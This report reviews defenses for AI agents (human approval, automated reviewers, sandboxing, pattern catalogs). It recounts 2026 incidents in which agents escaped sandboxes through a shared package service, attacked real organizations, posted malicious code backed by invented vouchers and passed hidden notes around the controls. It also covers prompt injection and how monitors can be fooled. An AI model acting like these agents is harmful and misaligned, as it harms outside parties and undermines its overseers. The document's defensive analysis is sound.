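A quick filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reconsiders those. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of the actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. They also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

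In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would have known they hadn't agreed to that, which is a strong reason to keep asking people about some actions.

The experiment with paid testers suggests the opposite. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused only 6. If auto mode and the testers had both checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. A second reviewer adds little unless they pay attention or have information the software lacks.

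Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have saved manual approval for riskier work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

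OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that, like CaMeL, records where data came from and blocks forbidden actions. In tests on two small open models, it reduced harmful runs from 52 to 6 of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks. The researchers suggest asking a person only when the monitor's records are incomplete.

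### Would fewer requests make people more careful?

Suppose an approver gets 200 requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, which is one every five days on average. If the approver catches half of the harmful requests, one gets through about every ten days. If the approver catches them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, one gets through about every six days, only slightly better than one every five days with no checkpoint.

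Now suppose a sandbox removes 160 harmless requests a day, leaving 40 a day, of which 1 in 200 is harmful. If the approver still catches half of the harmful ones, one gets through every ten days, as before, and the sandbox only saves the approver time. If the approver becomes more careful and catches three-quarters, one gets through every 20 days.

At 16.3 seconds each, 200 plain prompts take 54 minutes a day. Forty requests with the fullest display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would take 22 minutes. An approver with fewer requests could therefore spend longer on each one, using a display that seems to help people refuse harmful requests.

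It is unclear whether reviewers' attention improves by itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends five approval requests a day may be safer than one that sends 500, because the reviewer will still be reading the requests. This is plausible, but the paper's results come from a model of fatigue, not a study of people.

Yan's experiment is closer to a test. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 11 actions the task required, so participants saw 10 requests instead of 18. This raised the share of requests that were for excessive actions from 39% to 70%. Participants in this group approved 46.1% of the excessive requests, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18, so there was no sign that seeing fewer requests made them more careful. But 18 requests are too few to tire anybody, and excessive actions were common in both groups.

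Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. The rules reduced the average number of requests to 10.9, but participants approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, the result shows that a design can interrupt people less often while also protecting them less.

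To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign approvers to review either 200 or 40 requests a day for several weeks, with harmful requests equally rare in both groups.

### When to ask a person

Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that agents need verifiable approval from a person. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) presents the opposing view that companies will soon run thousands of agents, too many for human approval to be a general solution.

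The arithmetic supports the objection if people have to approve routine steps. A thousand agents that each make 200 requests a day would need about 900 hours of attention a day, or more than 110 full-time approvers, even at 16 seconds per request. If an automated reviewer sent a person the same share of requests as in OpenAI's snapshot, that person would get about 830 a day and could spend half a minute on each. But they would see only the actions the reviewer had refused, and would miss the harmful ones it had allowed.

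Human approval makes most sense when requests are rare, the action is hard to undo, the display makes the consequences clear and the work can wait for an answer. It also helps if the approver knows something that the software can't reliably work out, such as whether the user really meant to delete a shared folder. A large bank transfer often meets these conditions. When an agent runs a hundred shell commands in an afternoon, a sandbox or an automated reviewer is a better choice, because the later commands meet almost none of them. Anthropic made automated review the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

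## Sandboxing and least privilege: evidence from incidents

A sandbox limits an agent whether or not anyone is watching, so approval fatigue doesn't weaken it. It can still fail. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, outsiders' systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents broke through the isolation around them. The agents in the other two cases already had internet access, so they didn't need to.

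### The parts of a sandbox

The most basic part of sandboxing separates the code an agent runs from the rest of the machine. The operating system can restrict an ordinary process, as OpenBSD's pledge does. A container gives a group of processes its own files and network connection. But containers on one machine share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel can get out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to defeat the software that runs the virtual machine, which usually offers much less to attack. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start, which adds up for a company that runs thousands of agents.

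File limits determine which folders the agent can read and which it can change. A coding agent needs the project it is working on, but not the user's saved passwords. These limits don't protect anything left inside the sandbox. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of the human operators was.

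Network rules are safest when they refuse every connection except those on a short list. Software outside the sandbox enforces the list, so the agent can't edit the list. This stops the agent from attacking a stranger's website or sending data to an attacker's server, but the agent can still misuse the permitted sites, many of which allow uploads as well as downloads.

A hijacked agent can copy any credential in its sandbox, such as a password or key, and use it elsewhere. To prevent this, software outside the sandbox can hold the credential and attach it to approved requests, much as OpenSSH's monitor signs data without releasing the server's private key. If the agent has to hold a credential, a short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. Neither method stops the agent from misusing the credential during its task, so the credential should also permit only what the task requires.

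All these parts control access, meaning what the agent can do. Authority is what the people in charge have allowed it to do. Least privilege aims to keep access as close to authority as possible. A sandbox enforces only the access that somebody has configured, so it can work as configured and still permit actions that nobody authorized. It can also break and give the agent access that nobody configured. In its review of the summer's incidents, the trade publication ComplexDiscovery warned against conflating these two problems.

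### AISI: a sandbox with open internet access

AISI measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In its tests, agents try to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

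In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which helped contain the agent after it had got past AISI's own sandbox. The agent briefly had access to the isolated environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduced.

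No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems. The problem was that the agents could reach systems outside the range, while AISI meant to authorize attacks only inside it. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But AISI hadn't told the agents what they could do with the internet, and the network rules didn't enforce any limit either.

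Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and had released a toolkit for sandboxing agents in August 2025. However, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and said it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

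A list of permitted sites would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions. But the agent submitted its malicious code to GitHub, where programmers also publish many security tools. If AISI had permitted all of GitHub, the agent could still have submitted the code. AISI would have had to allow downloads from GitHub and block posting, or copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand. Copying is simpler, but then the test can't measure how well an agent finds its own tools.

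An agent's access can also exceed its authority in ordinary use. Michael Vallas, of the security vendor Goldilock Secure, gives a secondhand account of an incident at PocketOS. An agent with legitimate access to a live database and its backups tried to fix what looked like a configuration problem and deleted both in nine seconds. If the account is accurate, stronger sandboxing would not have helped, but a credential that couldn't delete backups would have left the company with a copy.

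### OpenAI: a way out through a shared service

OpenAI intended its agents to have no internet access while they worked on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch those packages.

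This design is reasonable and resembles privilege separation, but it makes the service part of the sandbox's security boundary. OpenSSH's monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, while Artifactory is a large commercial product with many functions.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through it. Between July 10 and 13, while looking for answers to their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

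OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls initially blocked it, and it got out only through Artifactory, which those controls didn't block.

This was a true breakout, but excess access also contributed. Many agents shared one Artifactory credential that let them upload files as well as fetch packages. Without exploiting any flaw, agents that were supposed to work separately used it to exchange notes on what they had discovered, including ways to get online. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, but the agents soon found another way to leave messages.

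OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory improperly, but the staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
- On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory. It took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

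Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's investigators to discover this.

### Anthropic: an internet connection nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. All six took place in environments run by Irregular, a company that builds security tests. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the environments had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

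In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In a third test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

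Like AISI's agents, these agents used an open connection, but here nobody had decided to open it. A reviewer who read only the design would have missed the problem, because the design specified no internet access. A catalog entry can describe a safe arrangement, but somebody has to check that the running system matches it.

CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular blamed the incidents partly on unintentionally giving the models internet access. Irregular also argued that evaluators can't fully test models' cyber abilities without internet access. If so, evaluators can't seal every test off from the internet, and some tests will need network rules that allow access to only part of it.

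Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. In a later, longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

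### Which patterns were missing

| Organization | Weak point | Pattern that would have helped | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Network rules that allowed the whole internet | Network access denied by default, with a list of exceptions | AISI wanted realistic tests and had accepted the risk with earlier models |
| OpenAI | A shared service with its own internet access | A narrower service, with an independent barrier behind it | OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness for a weaker threat |
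| Anthropic | A network block that was not in place | A check that stops the test if the internet is reachable | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood the setup, and neither had validated every connection |

The ideas behind these patterns were old. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include denying access by default, the 2006 book of security patterns covers firewalls, and Halkidis and colleagues objected to relying on a single guard.

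Recent advice about agents was also available. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a benchmark for testing whether agents can break out of containers in March 2026, four months before AISI's own incident. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, had urged evaluators to look actively for agents that cheat on tests. AISI left out a protection that it had itself packaged for others to use, so a lack of published advice was not the problem.

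The case for prevention is strongest for Anthropic, since a working network block would have stopped all the attacks. It is weakest for OpenAI, where a service with fewer functions would probably have had fewer flaws but might still have had some. If OpenAI had filled a package store in advance and then disconnected it from the internet, that would have blocked this particular route out even if agents had taken the store over. The drawback is that agents couldn't install a package that nobody had foreseen.

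All three organizations have since added barriers. AISI is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. High-risk work can't reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached pages for specific needs.

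In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. By default, it now runs cyber tests in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and it keeps the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this setup before every evaluation, and should first have the model try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic has asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. The check before each evaluation follows the same logic as OpenSSH's refusal to run without its full sandbox.

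All three also introduced or expanded monitoring that can stop a run in progress. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors used in its investigation with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate may be optimistic for a new kind of attack. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. Another monitor, which reviews records afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led that monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A network block isn't vulnerable to this error because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

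### Instructions and impossible tasks

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state what the agent may do and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and a model may then infer that the websites it can reach are simulated.

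Written limits can greatly reduce how often an agent tests its sandbox, but their effect depends on the model, and they can't replace the sandbox. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with added signs that the attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its behavior when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

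Impossible tasks have the opposite effect. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Errors in some of AISI's prompts also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. These errors don't fully explain its behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

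A sandbox can make a task impossible. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online. It couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get online through Artifactory. The attempt failed, but a different agent succeeded later that month. A designer who tightens a sandbox therefore needs to check that the agent can still do its work and give it an acceptable way to stop when it can't. AISI and Anthropic now want evaluators to confirm that tasks are solvable, and OpenAI is training its models to report broken tasks or stop.

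### Why the incidents don't give a failure rate

Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12 of AISI's runs. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500 runs. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, mainly because they measure different things. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic searched a large collection of runs in which a model might have gained access. Neither figure applies to an office assistant with its usual safeguards switched on. AISI said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

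The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. By the end of July, it had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the attacks. AISI discovered its incident because an agent sent data through an anonymity network, which triggered a security alert. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

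The incidents are also not independent of each other, because Irregular ran the environments behind Anthropic's cases, a case at Meta and a separate one involving OpenAI's models. Counting each company's disclosure as a separate failure would overstate how many evaluators made this mistake. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argued that the first two disclosures, which came nine days apart, did not establish an industry pattern.

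Incident records mostly omit the attacks that sandboxes prevented. If a network rule blocks an agent's attempt to reach a stranger's server, there is no victim and usually no report. The companies' accounts include only a few such cases, including a connection that OpenAI's network controls blocked. Anthropic also found several faulty sandbox setups that its models had used without compromising anything outside. Without a count of blocked attempts, nobody can say whether the known incidents are a large or small share of what agents would have done with no sandbox.

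Public records of incidents don't yet fill this gap. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes unauthorized access to three organizations between April and July. The entry is dated September 1, before Anthropic disclosed the January incident, and its summary is AI-generated. Anthropic may soon have better data, because its new live monitor blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person each time. If Anthropic published the number of alerts, the number of runs and the type of sandbox, designers would have a first estimate of how often a sandbox is needed.

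## The catalogs now written for agents

A designer who wants to avoid the mistakes of the summer of 2026 can consult many documents. Some describe patterns, while others list risks, prescribe controls or specify how software should enforce a policy. Few include information on how well their advice works.

### Academic pattern catalogs

In 2024 Yue Liu and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, published *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, an early collection of 18 patterns based on a review of the literature. In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) value such catalogs as inventories but object that the entries often record a high-level choice, such as which type of planner to use, without explaining how the parts of an agent should work together.

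Dao and colleagues started from theory instead. They divided an agent into five subsystems, for reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents, and derived 12 patterns for problems within and between them. For example, Integrator keeps data consistent, and Controller provides ethical oversight. They acknowledge that many of the ideas are old and see their contribution as organizing them. Their evidence is a qualitative case study of ReAct, a common agent design, in which they identify weaknesses and suggest patterns to correct them. The case study shows where the patterns would fit but doesn't measure whether they help. It is also weaker evidence than the known uses behind the 1994 software catalog.

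*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) contains the largest academic catalog. Its 46 patterns come from recent AI research, industry practice and Milosevic and Rabhi's experience with standards for distributed business systems. The catalog is also the closest to a pattern language, because each entry names related patterns and there is a procedure for selecting among them. The selection is based on how much autonomy the agent needs, how strictly the industry is regulated, what data the agent handles and whether it has to learn. For a hospital system, the procedure leads to patterns for access control, audit trails and human authority over critical decisions.

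Safety is a small part of this catalog. Only 5 of the 46 patterns are in the governance and control group. Human approval is a pattern in another group, but no pattern is named for sandboxing or privilege separation. Many of the other patterns, such as caching and summarization, help an agent work well.

The entry for ReAct illustrates the difference between a catalog of agent patterns and a catalog of safe ones. In ReAct, the model reasons, takes an action, observes the result and decides what to do next. Milosevic and Rabhi recommend it because the agent can adapt to what it finds instead of following a rigid plan. This also makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, since what it finds can include an attacker's text. The entry doesn't mention this risk, and the template has no field for drawbacks, although Milosevic and Rabhi include consequences in their definition of a pattern.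 The entry lists six related patterns but omits plan-then-execute, the catalog's own alternative for an agent that reads untrusted text.

### OWASP's lists and guides

OWASP, the nonprofit that publishes the security cheat sheets, has produced more material on agents than any of these research groups. Its best-known document on agents is *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of ten risks from December 2025. According to the document, hundreds of contributors wrote it and a board of outside experts reviewed it. The board included people from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) also lists banks, Airbus and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) among those consulted.

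The table pairs each risk with an example from these two sources.

| Risk | Example | Real system? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak: an email makes Microsoft's Copilot send out private data | Yes |
| Tool misuse | An attack on Amazon Q, a coding assistant | Yes |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful access token leaks to a less trusted agent | No |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Output from a GitHub tool leads an agent to change code repositories | Yes |
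| Unexpected code execution | A web page makes Auto-GPT download and run a script | Yes |
| Memory and context poisoning | False "memories" mislead Google's Gemini in later sessions | Yes |
| Insecure communication between agents | A fake agent joins a group and receives its messages | No |
| Cascading failures | One false alarm makes defensive agents shut down a network | No |
| Exploitation of human trust | An agent wrongly assures a finance worker that a payment is safe | No |
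| Rogue agents | Replit's coding agent deletes a live database | Yes |

Six of the ten risks have an example from a real system, which is better support than many old security patterns had. However, several of these examples, including the Auto-GPT case, are researchers' demonstrations rather than attacks on real victims. More importantly, an incident is evidence that a risk exists, but a designer also needs evidence that the recommended protection works.

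Some of the recommended protections have much more evidence behind them than others. Sotiropoulos recommends sandboxing, strict limits on tools, and human approval of each action in a single line of advice. But approval of each action did badly in Anthropic's experiment, which someone with a limited budget would want to know before choosing.

The review process had the same weakness as the 1990s workshops for pattern writers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues quote a national cybersecurity agency that praised the draft as clear, well structured and rich in examples, which is a judgment about the writing. The expert reviewers may well have corrected technical mistakes, but there is no sign that anyone tested the protections as part of the review.

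OWASP has since made more use of incident data. In August 2026 it published a new edition of its separate top ten for all applications of language models. According to OWASP (2026), the contributors compared their ranking with thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency, or giving a model more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, of the security vendor Zenity, said it was the risk on which the experts' views and the incident record matched most clearly. This agreement is a good reason to put least privilege near the front of a catalog, although the ranking can't reflect incidents that nobody noticed or reported.

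OWASP's guidance for builders is in a separate document, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (November 2026), which covers architecture, identity, access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. It describes technical practices and controls that a pattern writer could use, but it isn't a pattern catalog. OWASP also published a maturity framework in June 2026. Such frameworks help an organization judge how far its security work has progressed, rather than help it design an agent.

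OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. A company that already follows one of those frameworks can look up which of its controls apply to a vulnerability such as agent goal hijack. The crosswalk helps with compliance and finding gaps, but it can't make a weak control stronger, and someone has to update it whenever one of the frameworks changes.

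### An agent entry in pattern format

Open Security Architecture, a website that publishes security patterns, has an entry much closer to the classic format. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, by Aurelius and Vitruvius, gives the context, when to use the pattern and when not to, the usual difficulties, the threats the pattern resists and the assumptions it makes. For example, it advises against the pattern for AI that only answers questions and has no tools. It also assigns responsibilities. The business owner, rather than the programmer, has to decide what an agent may do without approval, because programmers tend to allow everything unless told otherwise.

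The entry covers seven areas, from isolation to incident response, and draws on 33 controls from NIST's general catalog. It is a security program written up as a pattern, and Cordeiro and colleagues would probably have rejected it because they excluded patterns that merely bundled others.

Aurelius and Vitruvius overstate some of the protections. They write that several layers of guardrails, with adversarial testing, ensure that an injected instruction can't redirect the agent. They give no test results for this claim, and it is doubtful against attackers who adapt. According to the entry, the pattern also addresses 463 attack techniques. Like Cordeiro and colleagues' check against the same library, this count measures coverage and gives little indication of how well the protections work.

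Some of the entry's cross-references are wrong too. It cites a guardrail-bypass risk as number 11 on OWASP's agentic list, which has only ten items. It uses number 10 for attacks that exploit trust between agents, but OWASP's number 10 is rogue agents. Numbers 4 and 9 don't match either. Aurelius and Vitruvius last updated the entry in March 2026, three months after OWASP published the list. A reader who followed these references would find the wrong advice. Aurelius and Vitruvius are apparently pseudonyms, so readers can't judge the entry by its authors' experience either.

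### A standard for enforcing policies

The Agent Control Standard instead specifies how an agent should pause at certain points and let a separate program, called a guardian, decide what happens next. A draft of version 0.1.0 defines 16 such points, including the start of a session, a tool call and the storing of a memory. The guardian can allow the step, deny it, modify it, ask a person or defer the decision. For instance, if the calendar assistant tried to email an outsider, the guardian could stop the message before it was sent.

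OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is useful infrastructure for design patterns. It explains that a company could write its rules once and apply them to agents from several vendors. But it leaves the content of the rules to each company, so a guardian that allows everything could conform to the standard.

A basic version of the standard also can't support the strongest designs. CaMeL and FIDES rely on information about where each piece of data came from. The draft puts that information in an optional part, so an agent can conform without it. The guardian would then receive the address the assistant is trying to email, but not whether that address came from the user or from notes that an attacker had edited. A designer considering a product that follows the standard therefore needs to check which optional parts it includes.

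The guardian can also check only the steps that the agent's software reports. If it allows an agent to run a program, it may not detect what the program does afterward, so a sandbox is still necessary to limit what the program can do.

### Official guidance and separate standards bodies

Six government agencies also jointly published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026, and the NCSC followed with interim advice in August. The joint document's title suggests that it is mainly for organizations adopting agents, which make different decisions from the people who build them.

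NIST mostly works with controls. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. It has also asked the public for information about agent security and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Forkast reports that NIST, OWASP and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, are defining rules for agents without formal coordination, although their work is converging.

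The lack of coordination is already causing confusion over names. Microsoft has its own Agent Control Specification, which also standardizes the points at which software checks an agent's actions. Both documents are abbreviated ACS.

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a reply to NIST's request for information, scores 16 security frameworks for multi-agent systems against 193 threats.

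One catalog began with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. Its developers prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part and explain why each threat was different from those facing a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, removing or revising redundant or wrong ones. The 193 main threats in the final list fall into nine categories, including data leakage, memory poisoning and non-determinism (a model's tendency to behave differently from one run to the next).

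Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on every threat using a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic guidance ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage, and scored highest for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office scored highest for the development and operation phases. Non-determinism had the lowest average score across the frameworks, 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

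The 65.3% is easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues also found that no framework covered a majority of any category, which would be impossible if OWASP covered 65.3% of the threats in the ordinary sense. The likely explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just below the 2 that the researchers considered the minimum acceptable. On such a scale, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33.3%. If 0% meant no coverage and 100% meant full coverage, OWASP's score would be

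$$\frac{1.96-1}{3-1}\approx 48\%.$$

OWASP's framework leads by this measure, but it still lacks about half of what the researchers were looking for.

Coverage also depends on the list of threats, which an AI model drafted and one person initially reviewed. The list includes approvers who click without reading, which is a well-documented problem, and attackers who tamper with an agent's records of its own running costs, which seems much less pressing. A plain average gives every threat the same weight. The list also leaves out threats that a single agent already faces, so a framework could score badly on coverage and still be good advice for an ordinary email assistant.

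A high score means that a framework discusses a threat. The score doesn't measure whether the recommended protection stops an attack, how many legitimate tasks the agent can still complete, or whether a designer could follow the advice correctly.

### A worked entry: plan then execute

None of these documents quite shows what a vetted entry would look like, so the table gives an example for the plan-then-execute pattern. The first eight fields are the classic ones, and the old catalogs often lacked the last five.

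| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Plan then execute |
| Context | An agent has tools that can do damage and must read text that strangers can influence. The user's request is enough to determine the steps. |
| Problem | Text returned by a tool can make the model add a harmful action. |
| Solution | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. Ordinary software refuses every call that isn't on the list. |
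| Example | To send John Doe today's schedule, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing John. |
| Known uses | A teaching program from ReversecLabs. The research system CaMeL uses the related code-then-execute pattern. |
| Consequences | Injected text can't add a tool call. The agent can't add steps in response to what it finds, so the pattern suits bug fixing and other open-ended work badly. |
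| Related patterns | Code then execute allows loops and conditions. A human checkpoint can protect calls that nobody can undo. ReAct is a more flexible alternative without this protection. |
| Attacker model | The attacker knows the design, can write text that the tools return and wants an extra action. The attacker can't change the user's request, the descriptions of the tools or the software that enforces the list. |
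| Evidence | The argument is that the list is complete before the attacker's text arrives. In the closest benchmark test, a tool filter cut the success of the strongest attack from almost half to 7.5%. |
| Residual risk | The attacker can still change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of the email. If the agent passes text to a second agent, that text may shape the second agent's plan. |
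| Models tested | GPT-4o, with the tool filter only |
| Review date | December 2026, and again after a reported bypass or a change of model or tools |

The last five fields show weaknesses that the classic fields leave out. For example, the evidence for plan-then-execute is indirect, because it comes from a tool filter. A tool filter fixes which tools the agent may use, but not how many times or in what order, so plan-then-execute should be stricter and might do better. A designer would want a direct test on a newer model than GPT-4o.

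Plan then execute has a more serious problem when an attacker controls a tool server. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Aurelius and Vitruvius warn that whoever runs a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, where the model will read them but the user may not see them. Because the model must read the descriptions before it plans, the attacker can get a harmful call into the plan itself, which the software will then enforce. The pattern is safe only if somebody vets the tools first. A pattern language would show this dependency as an arrow from a tool registry, a checked list of approved tools, to plan then execute.

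How a catalog classifies a pattern also affects whether designers find it. Milosevic and Rabhi list plan then execute as pattern 41, but they put it under planning and describe its purpose as separating the plan from its execution. A designer looking under governance and control for protection against prompt injection wouldn't find this pattern.

### Which catalogs supply the missing fields

| Catalog | Attacker model | Evidence | Residual risk | Models tested | Review date |
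|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Injection through untrusted data or the user's prompt | Arguments and ten case studies on paper | Yes | None | No |
| Milosevic and Rabhi | No field | References to research | No field | No field | No field |
| Aurelius and Vitruvius | A list of threats | No test results | Partly, under typical difficulties | None | Date of last update |

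Of the three, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues come closest to what a shared catalog needs on security, because they explain what an attacker can still do against each design. Only Aurelius and Vitruvius keep their entry up to date in public, but its mistaken references show that a recently updated entry hasn't necessarily been checked carefully.

The missing test results exist elsewhere, so much of the work in filling these fields would be collecting what researchers have already published. An entry could link to records like the 10,796 that Ghosh and colleagues released from their tests of NVIDIA's research assistant, so that readers who doubted a score could check the failures. The benchmark studies of CaMeL and similar systems already report which models they used.

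### One catalog or several

The main argument for a single catalog of agent patterns is still Alexander's, that a public stock of patterns is open to correction. If someone finds a flaw, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did when they connected several CaMeL agents, one correction would reach everyone who uses the catalog. With several catalogs, the flaw may be corrected in one and remain in the others. A single catalog would also give each pattern one name, and software could detect references to entries that don't exist, such as an eleventh item on a list of ten.

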